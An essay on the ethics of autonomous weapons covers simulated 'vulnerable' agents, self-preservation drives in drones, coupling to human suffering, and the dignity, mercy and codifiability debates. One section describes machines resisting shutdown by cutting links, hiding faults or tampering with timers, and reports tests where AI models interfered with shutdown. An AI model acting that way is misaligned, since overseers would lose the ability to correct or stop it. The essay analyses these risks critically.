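| Full, decoded | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that starts at zero and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps. The cognitive results are all close to that figure, which suggests that those Possessors let the Partner starve even when they had a good estimate of its hunger.

Training the decoder clearly helped the full version. For the affective version the intervals overlap, so the benefit is less certain. Coupled Possessors kept the Partner alive for a long time even with an untrained decoder, which produced estimates from random settings. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say that it needs further study. Perhaps a wrong estimate still gave the Possessor some reason to deliver food, and in this game even a rough habit of delivering food does much to keep the Partner alive.

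Yoshida and Man state that their method assumes both agents have identical encoders. The Possessor can interpret the Partner's expression because the Possessor would show the same expression in the same state. The assumption is a fair approximation for two animals of the same species, but it can fail even among people, as it does with the Parkinson's patients in Arkin's healthcare work.

The assumption mostly fails between a robot and a person. A robot might keep still when its battery is full and it has no work to do. If it interpreted people by comparison with itself, it would mistake an unconscious man for a contented one. Expressions in the simulation are also always accurate because a fixed function produces them, but people can hide or fake pain.

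Engineers can sometimes use a robot's ability to detect its own faults to help it recognise human pain. *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* describes mapping the movement of a person's shoulder onto a robot's arm. The robot already detects faults in its arm, which serves as its version of pain, and it uses the mapped movement to estimate when the person may be hurting. This is a sensible approach for a robot that helps people with shoulder injuries, because its arm resembles a human one. Designers could instead train a robot on recordings of people in pain. The robot might then recognise suffering more accurately, but its own vulnerability would play no part.

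### Coupling a weapon to people

Few of these ideas have an obvious military version. The Gradient's article on punishing robots, which sets out the functional account of machine guilt, comes close because it deals specifically with autonomous military robots. It recommends that engineers make these robots sensitive to the moral considerations in their area of work and responsive to human criticism and blame. But it predicts that they will be unable to feel pain, so they would learn from blame without the kind of vulnerability that Man and Damasio propose.

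An engineer who wanted to couple an armed robot to the people around it would have to decide whose suffering counts and how much. An army might choose a weight of 1 for its own troops, 0.5 for civilians and zero for enemy soldiers. An enemy soldier's weight would have to change as soon as he surrendered or was wounded, so the robot would have to recognize surrender and injury, with all the difficulties Sparrow describes. No fact about the world would show that 0.5 was the right weight for civilians, just as none could settle how many points Officers A and B should have given to a town's water supply. The engineer could just as easily enter a negative weight, which would reward the robot for making people suffer.

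The decoder would be of little use here. A quadcopter can monitor its battery and motor temperature, but these have little in common with bleeding or fear. From a few hundred metres up, it might not be able to see a person's face.

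## Whether a weapon should try to preserve itself

To apply Man and Damasio's idea to a weapon, engineers would first have to give the weapon a reason to protect itself. Arkin thinks a military robot should have no such reason.

### The case for an expendable robot

Soldiers who kill civilians often say afterwards that they believed they were under attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, point out that a robot never needs this excuse, because it can put civilian lives above its own existence. They argue that an ethical robot must do so, and they doubt that a human soldier could easily meet that standard, if at all.

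In a hypothetical case, a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. It carries either a family of four who missed the sign or a bomb. A soldier in the road has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and if he holds fire and there is a bomb, he will die. A robot in his place can hold fire, and at worst the army loses a machine.

Even a modest stake in its own survival could change what the robot does. Let p be the probability that the car carries a bomb, n the number of civilians in it if it doesn't, and s the value the robot places on itself, measured in civilian lives. Firing costs (1 − p)n civilian lives on average and waiting costs ps, so the robot fires when

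s > n(1 − p) / p

If the probability of a bomb is 50%, the robot fires only if it values itself more than four civilians. At 90%, it fires if it values itself at more than 0.44 of a civilian. A robot that valued itself at half a civilian would then fire, despite a 10% chance of killing an innocent family. Arkin's robot places no value on itself, so it always waits.

This advantage disappears when other people are in danger. Arkin and colleagues would let the robot defend human soldiers, so if six of them stood behind it at the checkpoint, most of the dilemma would return. They would also let the robot kill civilians as a side effect of its mission, within the limits of proportionality, but not as a side effect of defending itself.

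Armies will not treat every robot as disposable. The maker of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that can escort crewed aircraft, estimates that each one costs $2 million to $5 million (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*). A commander with only three might well order them to protect themselves.

### What a stake in survival might add

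Man and Damasio's proposal could have some benefits if it were extended to weapons. A weapon that monitored its own condition could detect a failing camera and turn back before it attacked the wrong target. If it had learned to avoid situations it could not recover from, it might be slower to start a fight. An enemy could also drive it away with a warning shot, which would have no effect on a machine that did not try to avoid its own destruction.

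The first benefit is real, but a rule against firing with a faulty camera would provide it without giving the weapon a drive to survive. The other two depend on how the weapon responds to danger. It might protect itself by retreating, but it could also shoot first.

An incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis shows how hard it is to predict how a stake in survival will affect behavior. Nathan Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes how American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried nuclear torpedoes, to make it surface in October 1962. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, in temperatures that reached 45°C, and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. But the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to a launch because he did not think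 the submarine was under attack.

Everyone aboard Arkhipov's submarine had their life to lose, so self-preservation alone does not explain why he held back. He differed from the others in how he read the Americans' actions, and a machine would not acquire that skill merely by being vulnerable.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

The philosopher and neuroscientist Nayef Al-Rodhan, in *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare*, considers a distant future in which robots learn morality from experience instead of from engineers' rules. He asks whose morality they would learn. In his account, human nature is emotional, amoral and egoistic, and the egoism comes largely from an inborn drive to survive. Robots that mirrored these traits would have a strong interest in preserving themselves and be less inclined to sacrifice themselves in war.

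This is speculation, and a robot that learned from people would not necessarily copy all their traits. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents, for example, had needs only because their designers programmed them in. But the vulnerability proposal would deliberately install the trait that Al-Rodhan fears robots might acquire.

Self-preservation would make many existing weapons useless, because they attack by destroying themselves. Loitering munitions circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report at least 24 new models across 16 countries since about 2015. The V2U, which Russia deployed in 2025, is one such weapon. Just Security reports that the quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, also detonated on impact, though their operators had selected the targets.

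The Israeli Harpy can return to base if it finds no radar to attack, but it is destroyed when it attacks one. A Harpy with a strong drive to survive would therefore best satisfy that drive by never finding a radar.

If a drone preserves itself by not diving into its target, it might carry its live warhead back to the crew that launched it. No army would knowingly buy such a drone, even though it might seem safer because it doesn't kill the people it is aimed at.

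A drive to survive makes military sense only for machines that an army expects to get back, and the Pentagon is investing heavily in cheap ones. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the new Autonomous Warfare Command must supply "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means that the enemy loses more money in the fighting than the United States does.

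### Civilians first, the machine last

A strict ranking like the one in Asimov's laws might reconcile the two proposals. A weapon could not obey a ban on harming anyone at all, but it could follow a military version:

1. Do not harm civilians or people who are hors de combat.
2. Carry out lawful orders.
3. Protect yourself.

A drone with this ranking that came under rifle fire in an empty desert could climb away or, if its orders allowed, shoot back. Over a crowded market, it could only climb away, and the army would lose it if that failed. Arkin could accept both results, and the drone would still protect itself to some extent.

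The ranking is hard to apply to small risks. Taken literally, it puts avoiding any chance of harming a civilian above both the mission and the certain loss of the machine. A weapon can never be sure that a building is empty, so it would hardly ever fire. Designers would have to choose a level of risk low enough to ignore, and below that level the drive to survive could determine whether the weapon fires. If they chose 1%, a drone might fire to save itself in 1,000 encounters, each with just under a 1% chance of killing a bystander, and kill almost ten people on average.

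They could avoid this by tolerating small risks only for attacks that the mission requires, and forbidding any shot that serves only to save the machine. But the resulting robot would be very close to Arkin's expendable one, except that it could also dodge.

Self-interest could also distort how the machine classifies people. If the same training process rewards survival and adjusts the software that identifies targets, the machine might learn to label people it is unsure about as armed, because that label permits it to shoot and shooting helps it survive. It would then kill civilians while still obeying the ranking. Training the recognition software separately should reduce this risk.

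Even if the ranking works, the protection for civilians comes from its first rule, not from the machine's vulnerability or the link with other people's feelings that Man and Damasio wanted.

### Whose suffering would count

A designer might instead try coupling, in which a machine's drive rises when someone else's does. Nobody seems to have tested this on a weapon, so the following is inferred from how the simulated agents behave.

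A weapon coupled only to its own side would treat a threat to its troops as a threat to itself. Shooting the source of the threat would reduce its drive, and nothing would count against shooting too early. The weapon would have something like a soldier's loyalty to comrades, but also the readiness to fire that Arkin hoped to remove. Civilians and enemy soldiers might be safer with a weapon that was coupled to no one.

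Equal concern for the enemy could stop the weapon from fighting at all. Suppose ten enemy soldiers are about to overrun a post and kill the four soldiers inside. If the weapon gives each friendly soldier a weight of 1 and each enemy soldier a weight of e, it attacks only when

4 > 10e

which means that e must be below 0.4. At full equality it would let the post fall, because killing ten people to save four makes the total worse. An enemy could make itself safe from the weapon simply by attacking in larger numbers. The laws of war do not require this comparison, since soldiers may kill any number of enemy fighters to save one comrade. An army would probably lower e until the weapon attacked whenever its commanders wanted, and by then its concern for the enemy would have little effect.

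Coupling would be easiest between drones, because Yoshida and Man's method requires partners to express their internal states in the same way, and two identical quadcopters do. Engineers who added coupling to a swarm could therefore end up with armed machines that protect one another well but do a poor job of protecting people.

Tying a weapon's drives only to the welfare of civilians, and not to its own survival, avoids most of these dangers. But the weapon would have to estimate from the air how civilians were faring, and in practice that estimate would do much the same job as the harm estimate in Arkin's governor.

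### Using force to protect an uncrewed vehicle

During a war, enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets whether or not they shoot at a drone, so the drone's side doesn't need a right of self-defence to attack them. That right matters more on peacetime patrols and in international crises, when troops may usually fire only in response to an actual or imminent attack.

Trumbull writes in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* that armies around the world tell their personnel they have a right, and even an obligation, to defend themselves and their units. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) describes several ways to understand this right. It may be a small part of the nation's right of self-defence, which the government delegates to its units. It may reflect the criminal law, which lets people defend themselves and others, or it may be an order to use force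 in certain conditions. The criminal-law explanation fits a machine badly, because a vehicle with no one aboard has no life to defend. But a government could delegate authority to protect its drones, or order its forces to protect them.

The US standing rules of engagement do not clearly settle whether force may be used to protect a drone. The self-defence passage quoted in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (Lin, 2016) refers to "unit commanders" and "military members", and also covers the defence of other US forces nearby. If an anti-aircraft radar locks on to a crewed US aircraft, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar. Lin asks whether the operator of an armed drone may do the same, and answers only that it surely depends on circumstances.

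Pentagon policy has become more permissive about autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed weapons under human supervision to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against very fast or very numerous attacks, but the weapons could not select humans as targets. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from senior review, provided they attack only "materiel targets". According to Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

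As written, the exemption for defending machines is broader than the one for defending people. A weapon that protects a crewed ship qualifies only if it provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The clause on uncrewed ships omits that condition, which is odd if a crew matters more than a machine. However, the exemption removes only one layer of review, and the laws of war and the rules of engagement still apply to every shot. The restriction to equipment targets also protects people less than it seems to, because an enemy missile launcher may have people operating it.

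Leys would make machines slower to use force. He considers crises before a war has begun, when he assumes a state may strike first only if the need is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate. The force it uses must also be proportionate to the attack. Leys argues that if an attack threatens only a machine, and returning fire would endanger people, the law may require the machine to hold its fire. He accepts that experts may disagree, since the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can justify self-defence.

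He proposes that a swarm of autonomous weapons should accept the first hit before firing back, unless human life is at risk. In his example, a radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm calculates that a missile will destroy 5% to 10% of its drones. The drones may take evasive action but may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. They would also wait if a child seemed to be pointing a grenade launcher at them. If the same missile were heading for a town, they could fire at once.

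The rule makes it less likely that a false alarm will start a war, and gives people more time to intervene. It also leaves evidence that an attack took place. Without it, a Harpy that dived at a radar in supposed self-defence might destroy the only data that could justify the strike.

Leys thinks these benefits clearly outweigh the small loss of fighting power. That is probably right for a swarm of cheap drones, but a navy might lose its only robotic warship to the first missile. Giving each drone a strong drive to survive would make the rule harder to follow, since each would have a reason to fire first.

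### Resistance to being switched off

A machine that values its own survival has a reason to avoid anything that would end it, including a command from its operators. If it can plan, it may recognise that cutting a communications link or hiding a fault would keep it running. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal.

An expendable machine could resist shutdown too. A drone whose only aim is to destroy a convoy can't do so once an operator has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on surviving. But this reason ends with the mission. A machine with a drive to survive would still have a reason to resist when technicians wanted to replace its software back in the hangar.

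In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some advanced AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, occasionally even after being told to allow it. The models may have been trying to finish their tasks, so the results are better evidence that single-minded goals are dangerous than that the models wanted to survive. A small attack drone that only recognises objects in images and steers towards them does not plan in this way, but armies may eventually put more capable software in their weapons.

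The obvious remedy is to reward the machine for accepting shutdown, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. The machine still resists if the reward is too small, and may provoke its operators into switching it off if the reward is too large, which an armed machine could do by attacking something it shouldn't. A physical cut-off that the software can't affect is safer. The 2023 directive requires the Pentagon to be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but a shutdown command can't reach a drone whose radio link has failed.

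Leys suggests an "auto-off" that deactivates a weapon after a set time without contact. A simple drone would not tamper with the timer, but a machine that could plan and had a drive to survive would have a reason to.

### The lives that restrain governments

Even if a machine has something at stake, losing it does not affect a nation the way a soldier's death does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the prospect of dead soldiers makes aggressive wars politically risky. Autonomous weapons remove much of that risk, so governments may start wars more readily and let small clashes between strong powers escalate.

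The argument applies even if the weapons obey the law. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do, and they expect the danger to grow as the weapons improve. More frequent wars could outweigh even a large drop in civilian deaths per war. If machines halved the civilian deaths in a typical war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

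In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, which Leys quotes, China similarly warned that these weapons "would reduce the threshold of war". The scholar Heather Roff adds that a state whose machines cannot die will be less likely to stop fighting. Leys rejects Roff's legal conclusion that such a state can never use defensive force proportionately. He argues that proportionality in law depends on comparing the force used on each side, not on counting every foreseeable harm of a longer war. His objection does not apply to her prediction about how governments will behave.

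Losing a machine rather than a person can also make it easier to avoid a war. After Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, a toll he considered disproportionate. He also suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer might have shot the drone down by mistake. Letting the incident pass would have been much harder if a pilot had died. Expendable machines may make it easier to back out of a confrontation as well as to enter one.

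The net effect is uncertain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mainly on historical comparisons and do not measure how much a given number of military deaths restrains a government. The restraint varies, since Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

Giving the machines a stake in their own survival would not restore this restraint. Even if a drone registers damage as a threat to itself, its destruction leaves no grieving family and puts little pressure on a minister to explain the war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead require armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. Soldiers would then have to accept danger partly so that their own government hesitates to go to war, and the governments that most need this restraint are the least likely to agree to the requirement.

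## Whether such designs can supply moral judgement

Even a weapon that obeyed every rule in its database and placed no value on itself might be the wrong sort of thing to decide who dies. Critics often combine several reasons for this view. In a 2018 report calling for a ban, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would lack the judgement to handle unforeseen situations, the compassion that leads people to treat each other humanely, and the ability to appreciate the value of a life. It tied all three objections to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people in war where no specific treaty does.

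An invented case helps separate these complaints from one another and from a fourth, about the reasons machines act on. An enemy soldier sits outside his dugout, reading a letter with his rifle across his knees. He has not surrendered, so the law permits an attack. A drone identifies him correctly and kills him. One critic objects that the drone only followed rules and could not judge whether killing him was right. Another grants that the killing was right but objects that the drone had no moral reason for it. Another thinks it disrespectful to have him killed by something that cannot grasp what his life was worth. Another points out that a human soldier might have spared him.

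### Whether rules can capture morality

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the codifiability objection in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can state what such judgement involves as a complete set of rules.
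2. People cannot do this.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues devote most of their effort to arguing that morality cannot be codified. They rely on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral judgement uses general principles at all. On a view like Dancy's, the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Even philosophers who believe in general principles often accept that people need judgement to apply them. If so, adding more rules will not help, because the machine would need judgement to apply those too.

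Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, adds that ethics is "a realm of meanings". Intentionally killing someone is murder unless both people are combatants in a war, the killer acts in self-defence, or the state has ordered an execution after a fair trial. To apply the word "murder" correctly, a machine would have to recognise intentions, rights and legitimate authority. Even a perfect list of exceptions would not explain why murder is so terrible. Sparrow thinks people understand this only through a wider network of moral and emotional responses.

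Sparrow uses a similar argument against weapons that ask a human when they are in doubt. He says it takes as much judgement to recognise a morally difficult question as to answer it. This seems too strong. A student nurse can often tell that a decision is beyond her, and an army could make a weapon ask before every attack near a town. But Sparrow's point applies to a weapon that must pick out the difficult cases by itself.

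Arkin's governor does not have moral judgement in McDowell's sense, but Arkin meant it only to keep a robot within the law on certain missions. Some of the worst acts in war break simple rules, which a weapon can follow without understanding the reasons for them. The philosopher Don Howard, in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired, because its orders would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. His argument assumes that somebody had entered the right coordinates and that no operator overrode the block.

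To rule out autonomous weapons, the objection must also assume that whatever selects a target needs moral judgement of its own, which torpedoes and mines lack. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that such weapons inherit their goals from people and can only malfunction, not commit war crimes. On this view, it is enough for the people who build and use the weapon to exercise judgement. That is reasonable for a weapon launched at tanks that a commander has just observed, but less convincing for a drone that searches a town all day, because nobody has exercised judgement about the particular people it finds.

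### Machines that learn virtue from examples

The other weak point is the assumption that a machine's judgement must consist of stated rules. Purves and colleagues follow Hubert Dreyfus in thinking that a computer must always rely on a list of instructions, which could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases, and that engineers might one day reproduce the workings of a human brain in a computer.

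Morality may have no complete code, but that does not show that a network trained on moral cases must fail at moral judgement. Such a network would follow precise instructions for multiplying numbers without containing a rule for every moral situation. Similarly, a chess program that has learned from millions of games carries out exact arithmetic, although nobody wrote it a rule for each good position.

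Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) defends this route. Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation, so he would add "moral learners" to Arkin's rules. Engineers would train neural networks until they developed dependable moral habits, much as parents bring up children. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle and puts good character before rules. Howard describes the proposal as a work in progress.

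Arkin objects that a trained network could not justify its choices and that operators could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that the justifications they give under pressure are rationalisations made up afterwards. He asks why anyone should demand more of robots, and expects research on explainable AI to help.

One reason to demand more is that armies can copy software. A soldier with a bad habit endangers the people near him, but an army might load a network with a bad habit into ten thousand drones. Howard answers critics who ask whose morality the machines should learn by saying that moral differences between robots are valuable, because people learn from their own moral differences. Copying weakens this answer, because an army would probably want all its drones of one type to behave alike.

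His second answer is better suited to weapons. Saudi and European healthcare robots might need different habits about touching patients, he says, but states broadly agree on the laws of war. Yet Howard wanted machines to learn how to handle the cases that written rules leave open, and agreement on the rules does not settle those cases. Officers A and B both accepted the proportionality rule but disagreed about the pumping station, so someone would have to decide which officer's answer to train the machine on.

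Language models offer some evidence of what learned behaviour can do without detailed rules. In *WARBENCH*, the best models usually recommended a lawful course of action, although they had no rules written for each war. They tended to make mistakes when weighing civilian harm against military goals, as someone persuaded by McDowell would expect. But the models may improve, and the test did not compare them with officers. The codifiability problem is therefore a serious objection to relying on written rules for hard cases, but only a reason for caution about learned behaviour.

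However, virtue in Aristotle's sense takes more than reliable behaviour. A generous person gives because she sees that someone needs help. Someone who gives the same amount to impress the neighbours does what generosity requires without being generous.

### The right act without the right reason

Purves and colleagues make a second objection that would apply even to a drone that never chose a wrong target:

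1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should act for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly the people a good soldier would.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers, a racist and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. If it seems wrong to send them to war even when both attack only lawful targets, then a soldier's reasons matter as well as his acts. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. Armies inevitably recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but Purves and colleagues distinguish this from a policy of deploying them in large numbers, and buying autonomous weapons would likewise be a policy.

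The examples are less clear than they look, because much of the unease about a racist soldier comes from the suspicion that he will break the rules one day. That suspicion is hard to set aside, even when we are asked to. Testing might settle whether the same worry applies to a machine.

The second premise depends on what it takes to have a reason. Purves and colleagues draw on accounts that require an agent to have something like a belief about what counts in favour of an act, or require some consideration to strike the agent as important. They think software meets neither requirement. A defender of these designs could answer that a drone responds to a child if it holds fire because it detects the child and would otherwise have fired. But a smoke alarm responds to smoke in the same way, so having a moral reason must involve more, and philosophers disagree about what.

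*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short too. It would rather deploy weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Whether this follows depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. Suppose that acting for the right reason scores 1, acting for no reason scores 0 and acting for the wrong reason scores −b. If q is the share of soldiers who act for the right reason, the troops' average score is

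q − (1 − q)b

and the machine's is 0. The machine does better only when

b > q / (1 − q)

If 90% of soldiers act for the right reason, bad motives outweigh good ones only if a bad motive is more than nine times as bad as a good one is good. If 60% do, the threshold falls to one and a half times. The reply is therefore much stronger for an undisciplined army than for a good one.

Results matter as well as motives. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and often misreads the facts, and a machine with no moral reasons that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, sending the machine instead of the soldier would prevent 15 wrongful ones, so it is hard to insist on the soldier merely because his motives are better.

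Purves and colleagues largely accept this. They treat the lack of right reasons as a standing objection that significantly better conduct could outweigh, not as grounds for an absolute ban. They also accept an awkward consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims, but a mine that could tell a soldier from a child would choose them, and would do so without moral reasons, so the objection applies only to the smart mine. They answer that the smart mine's ability to spare children also counts and would make it an improvement in that respect. This is surely right, but it means that the objection may rarely decide what an army should do when many lives are at stake, even though it would still apply to a weapon that complied perfectly with the law.

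### Respect for the person who dies

The dignity objection concerns what a killing does to its target:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must recognise him as someone whose life has value.
2. A machine cannot recognise this.
3. So letting a machine decide to kill someone violates his dignity, even if he is a lawful target.

Human Rights Watch argues that algorithms would reduce people to objects. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, think that programming a robot to "decide" to kill abandons the idea of human dignity, unlike cases where machines kill people by mistake. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, prefer this argument to the objection that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. Better technology might answer that objection, which also suggests that machines may freely kill soldiers as long as civilians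 are safe.

Sparrow traces the objection to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow writes that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, there is in a sense "no one who decides" whether its target should live or die.

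He also sees a difficulty with this framing, which treats the robot as the killer when it might only be a tool that a commander uses to kill someone he cannot yet identify. Human soldiers also sometimes kill people they have not identified. Heller cites "reconnaissance by fire", in which troops shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding without knowing who is there. His critics Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic answer that those troops still understand what it means to kill a person. That is true, but the commander who launches the drone understands it too.

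The remaining concern is that the commander may decide hours earlier and know less about who will die. An artillery officer who shells a grid reference may know just as little. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the worries about autonomous weapons differ from worries about any long-distance weapon. A critic could say that a shell kills whoever is there, whereas a drone selects who will die, and that only a person should make that selection. Many people find selection by a machine repellent, but it also lets the drone spare civilians whom the shell would have killed.

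*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* reports that opponents of these weapons have struggled to identify a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that violations would often be invisible. A family at the site of a strike may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target. This would make a rule based on the objection hard to enforce, but it doesn't refute the objection, since someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out.

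Another reply is that victims care about outcomes rather than the motives or understanding of whoever attacks them. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was much more destructive. Pilots controlled those drones, but people might prefer autonomous weapons for the same reason. Sparrow objects that consenting to autonomous weapons on this basis is close to coerced, because the only alternative civilians are offered is something worse.

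He is right that their preference would not justify the attack, but it still matters to the choice of weapon once an attack is going to happen. If a hostage asks for water instead of whisky, the kidnapper has a reason to bring water, even though the hostage has not consented to the kidnapping.

This reply works best for civilians, who might accept some disrespect in exchange for a better chance of living. The soldier with the letter may not get that better chance, because a human soldier might have killed him too. In that case, he would get nothing in return for any disrespect.

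Sparrow has also argued that using these weapons would show disrespect because so many people feel revulsion at them. Spitting on a grave is disrespectful for a similar reason, although the dead person feels nothing. Closer To Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* concludes that sending non-conscious agents to use violence against conscious beings undermines norms that matter to people, but does not necessarily violate human dignity. On either account, part of the wrong depends on attitudes that could change as the weapons become familiar.

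### Sparing someone the law lets you kill

The man with the letter is a lawful target, but many people would think better of a soldier who let him live. That thought leads to an objection about mercy:

1. The laws of war permit some killings that a compassionate person would choose not to carry out.
2. Machines have no compassion.
3. So machines would kill some people whom human soldiers would have spared.

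The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* argues that people can do good in war because they can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. Human Rights Watch adds that most people have an innate resistance to killing. According to Heller, the scholars Peter Asaro, Alex Leveringhaus and Robin Geiss want a human involved in each decision because only humans can choose not to kill.

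Unlike the dignity objection, this objection predicts who will die, so evidence could count against it. If soldiers hardly ever spare lawful targets, little mercy would be lost by replacing them with machines. The disputed Second World War figures on how few soldiers fired do not settle how often soldiers show mercy, because they do not show how much of the reluctance to fire came from compassion rather than fear.

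Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that mercy makes war more humane. He thinks that declining to kill when killing is lawful has unintended consequences that are more likely to make war worse, especially since biases and negative emotions accompany compassion. One can imagine a spared soldier killing two people the next morning, or troops pitying only enemies who look or speak like them. These costs are real, but they don't show that mercy usually does harm, and a spared soldier may simply survive the war.

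A better reply is that commanders can order restraint in advance. They could forbid drones to attack anyone who is neither firing nor moving towards their own lines. The man with the letter would then live, although the drone felt nothing for him. The objection therefore rests on a false premise, that only a compassionate attacker can spare people.

Such an order covers only the kinds of case someone thought of. A soldier might spare a weeping teenager who stumbles towards him holding a rifle he has plainly forgotten, but the drone's orders would let it shoot. Howard's moral learner might recognise the difference if its training included enough cases like this, so learned behaviour could narrow the gap further.

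Mercy can also stop atrocities that commanders want. The Ukrainian drones that reportedly flew in "Terminator Mode" were set to destroy anything in an area, and people given the same order might have hesitated to kill a farmer. A governor could block that attack, but only if the army that ordered it had installed one. Soldiers have also carried out many atrocities themselves, which limits how far their compassion can be relied on to prevent them.

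### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the battlefield accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Psychological research shows that real people are nothing like this, particularly under fire. Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

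Schwarz and Renic (2025) answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, published in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, where his article had also appeared. They deny that the case against these weapons depends on soldiers being good. In their view, the laws of war were made for flawed human beings, and machines that do not understand vulnerability or violent death do not fit that framework. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary, idealised machines. His figure of nearly 95% accuracy at detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls.

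In his reply, Heller agrees that company claims deserve suspicion. He accepts that autonomous weapons may not match soldiers in dense urban fighting for decades, "and perhaps never", though he expects them to do well sooner in the air and at sea. A state that wants to use such a weapon would have to show that, in that kind of fighting, the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He also argues that machines are easier to train, because they can practise in far more situations and no exercise can expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death.

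This position is much more modest than "only a matter of time", and more defensible. Heller's account of the law is less convincing. He says the law mostly works by "machine logic", because it relies on visible signs such as uniforms and raised hands rather than on people's intentions. That is true of a soldier in uniform, but Heller himself admits that two boys playing with toy guns would require human judgement, and there is no visible sign to rely on when weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

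Heller's best argument is a dilemma for critics of autonomous weapons. Critics who would reject the weapons even if they killed fewer civilians have to explain why the extra deaths are acceptable. Those who merely predict that machines will always do worse should change their minds if the prediction fails. Heller complains that Schwarz and Renic hold both positions at different points, and they do seem to.

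A critic can reasonably accept the first half of the dilemma, at least when the difference in deaths is small. Sparrow points out that nobody could justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. The standard that rights set does not depend on how often other people fail to meet it. The position is much harder to defend if the difference is thousands of lives.

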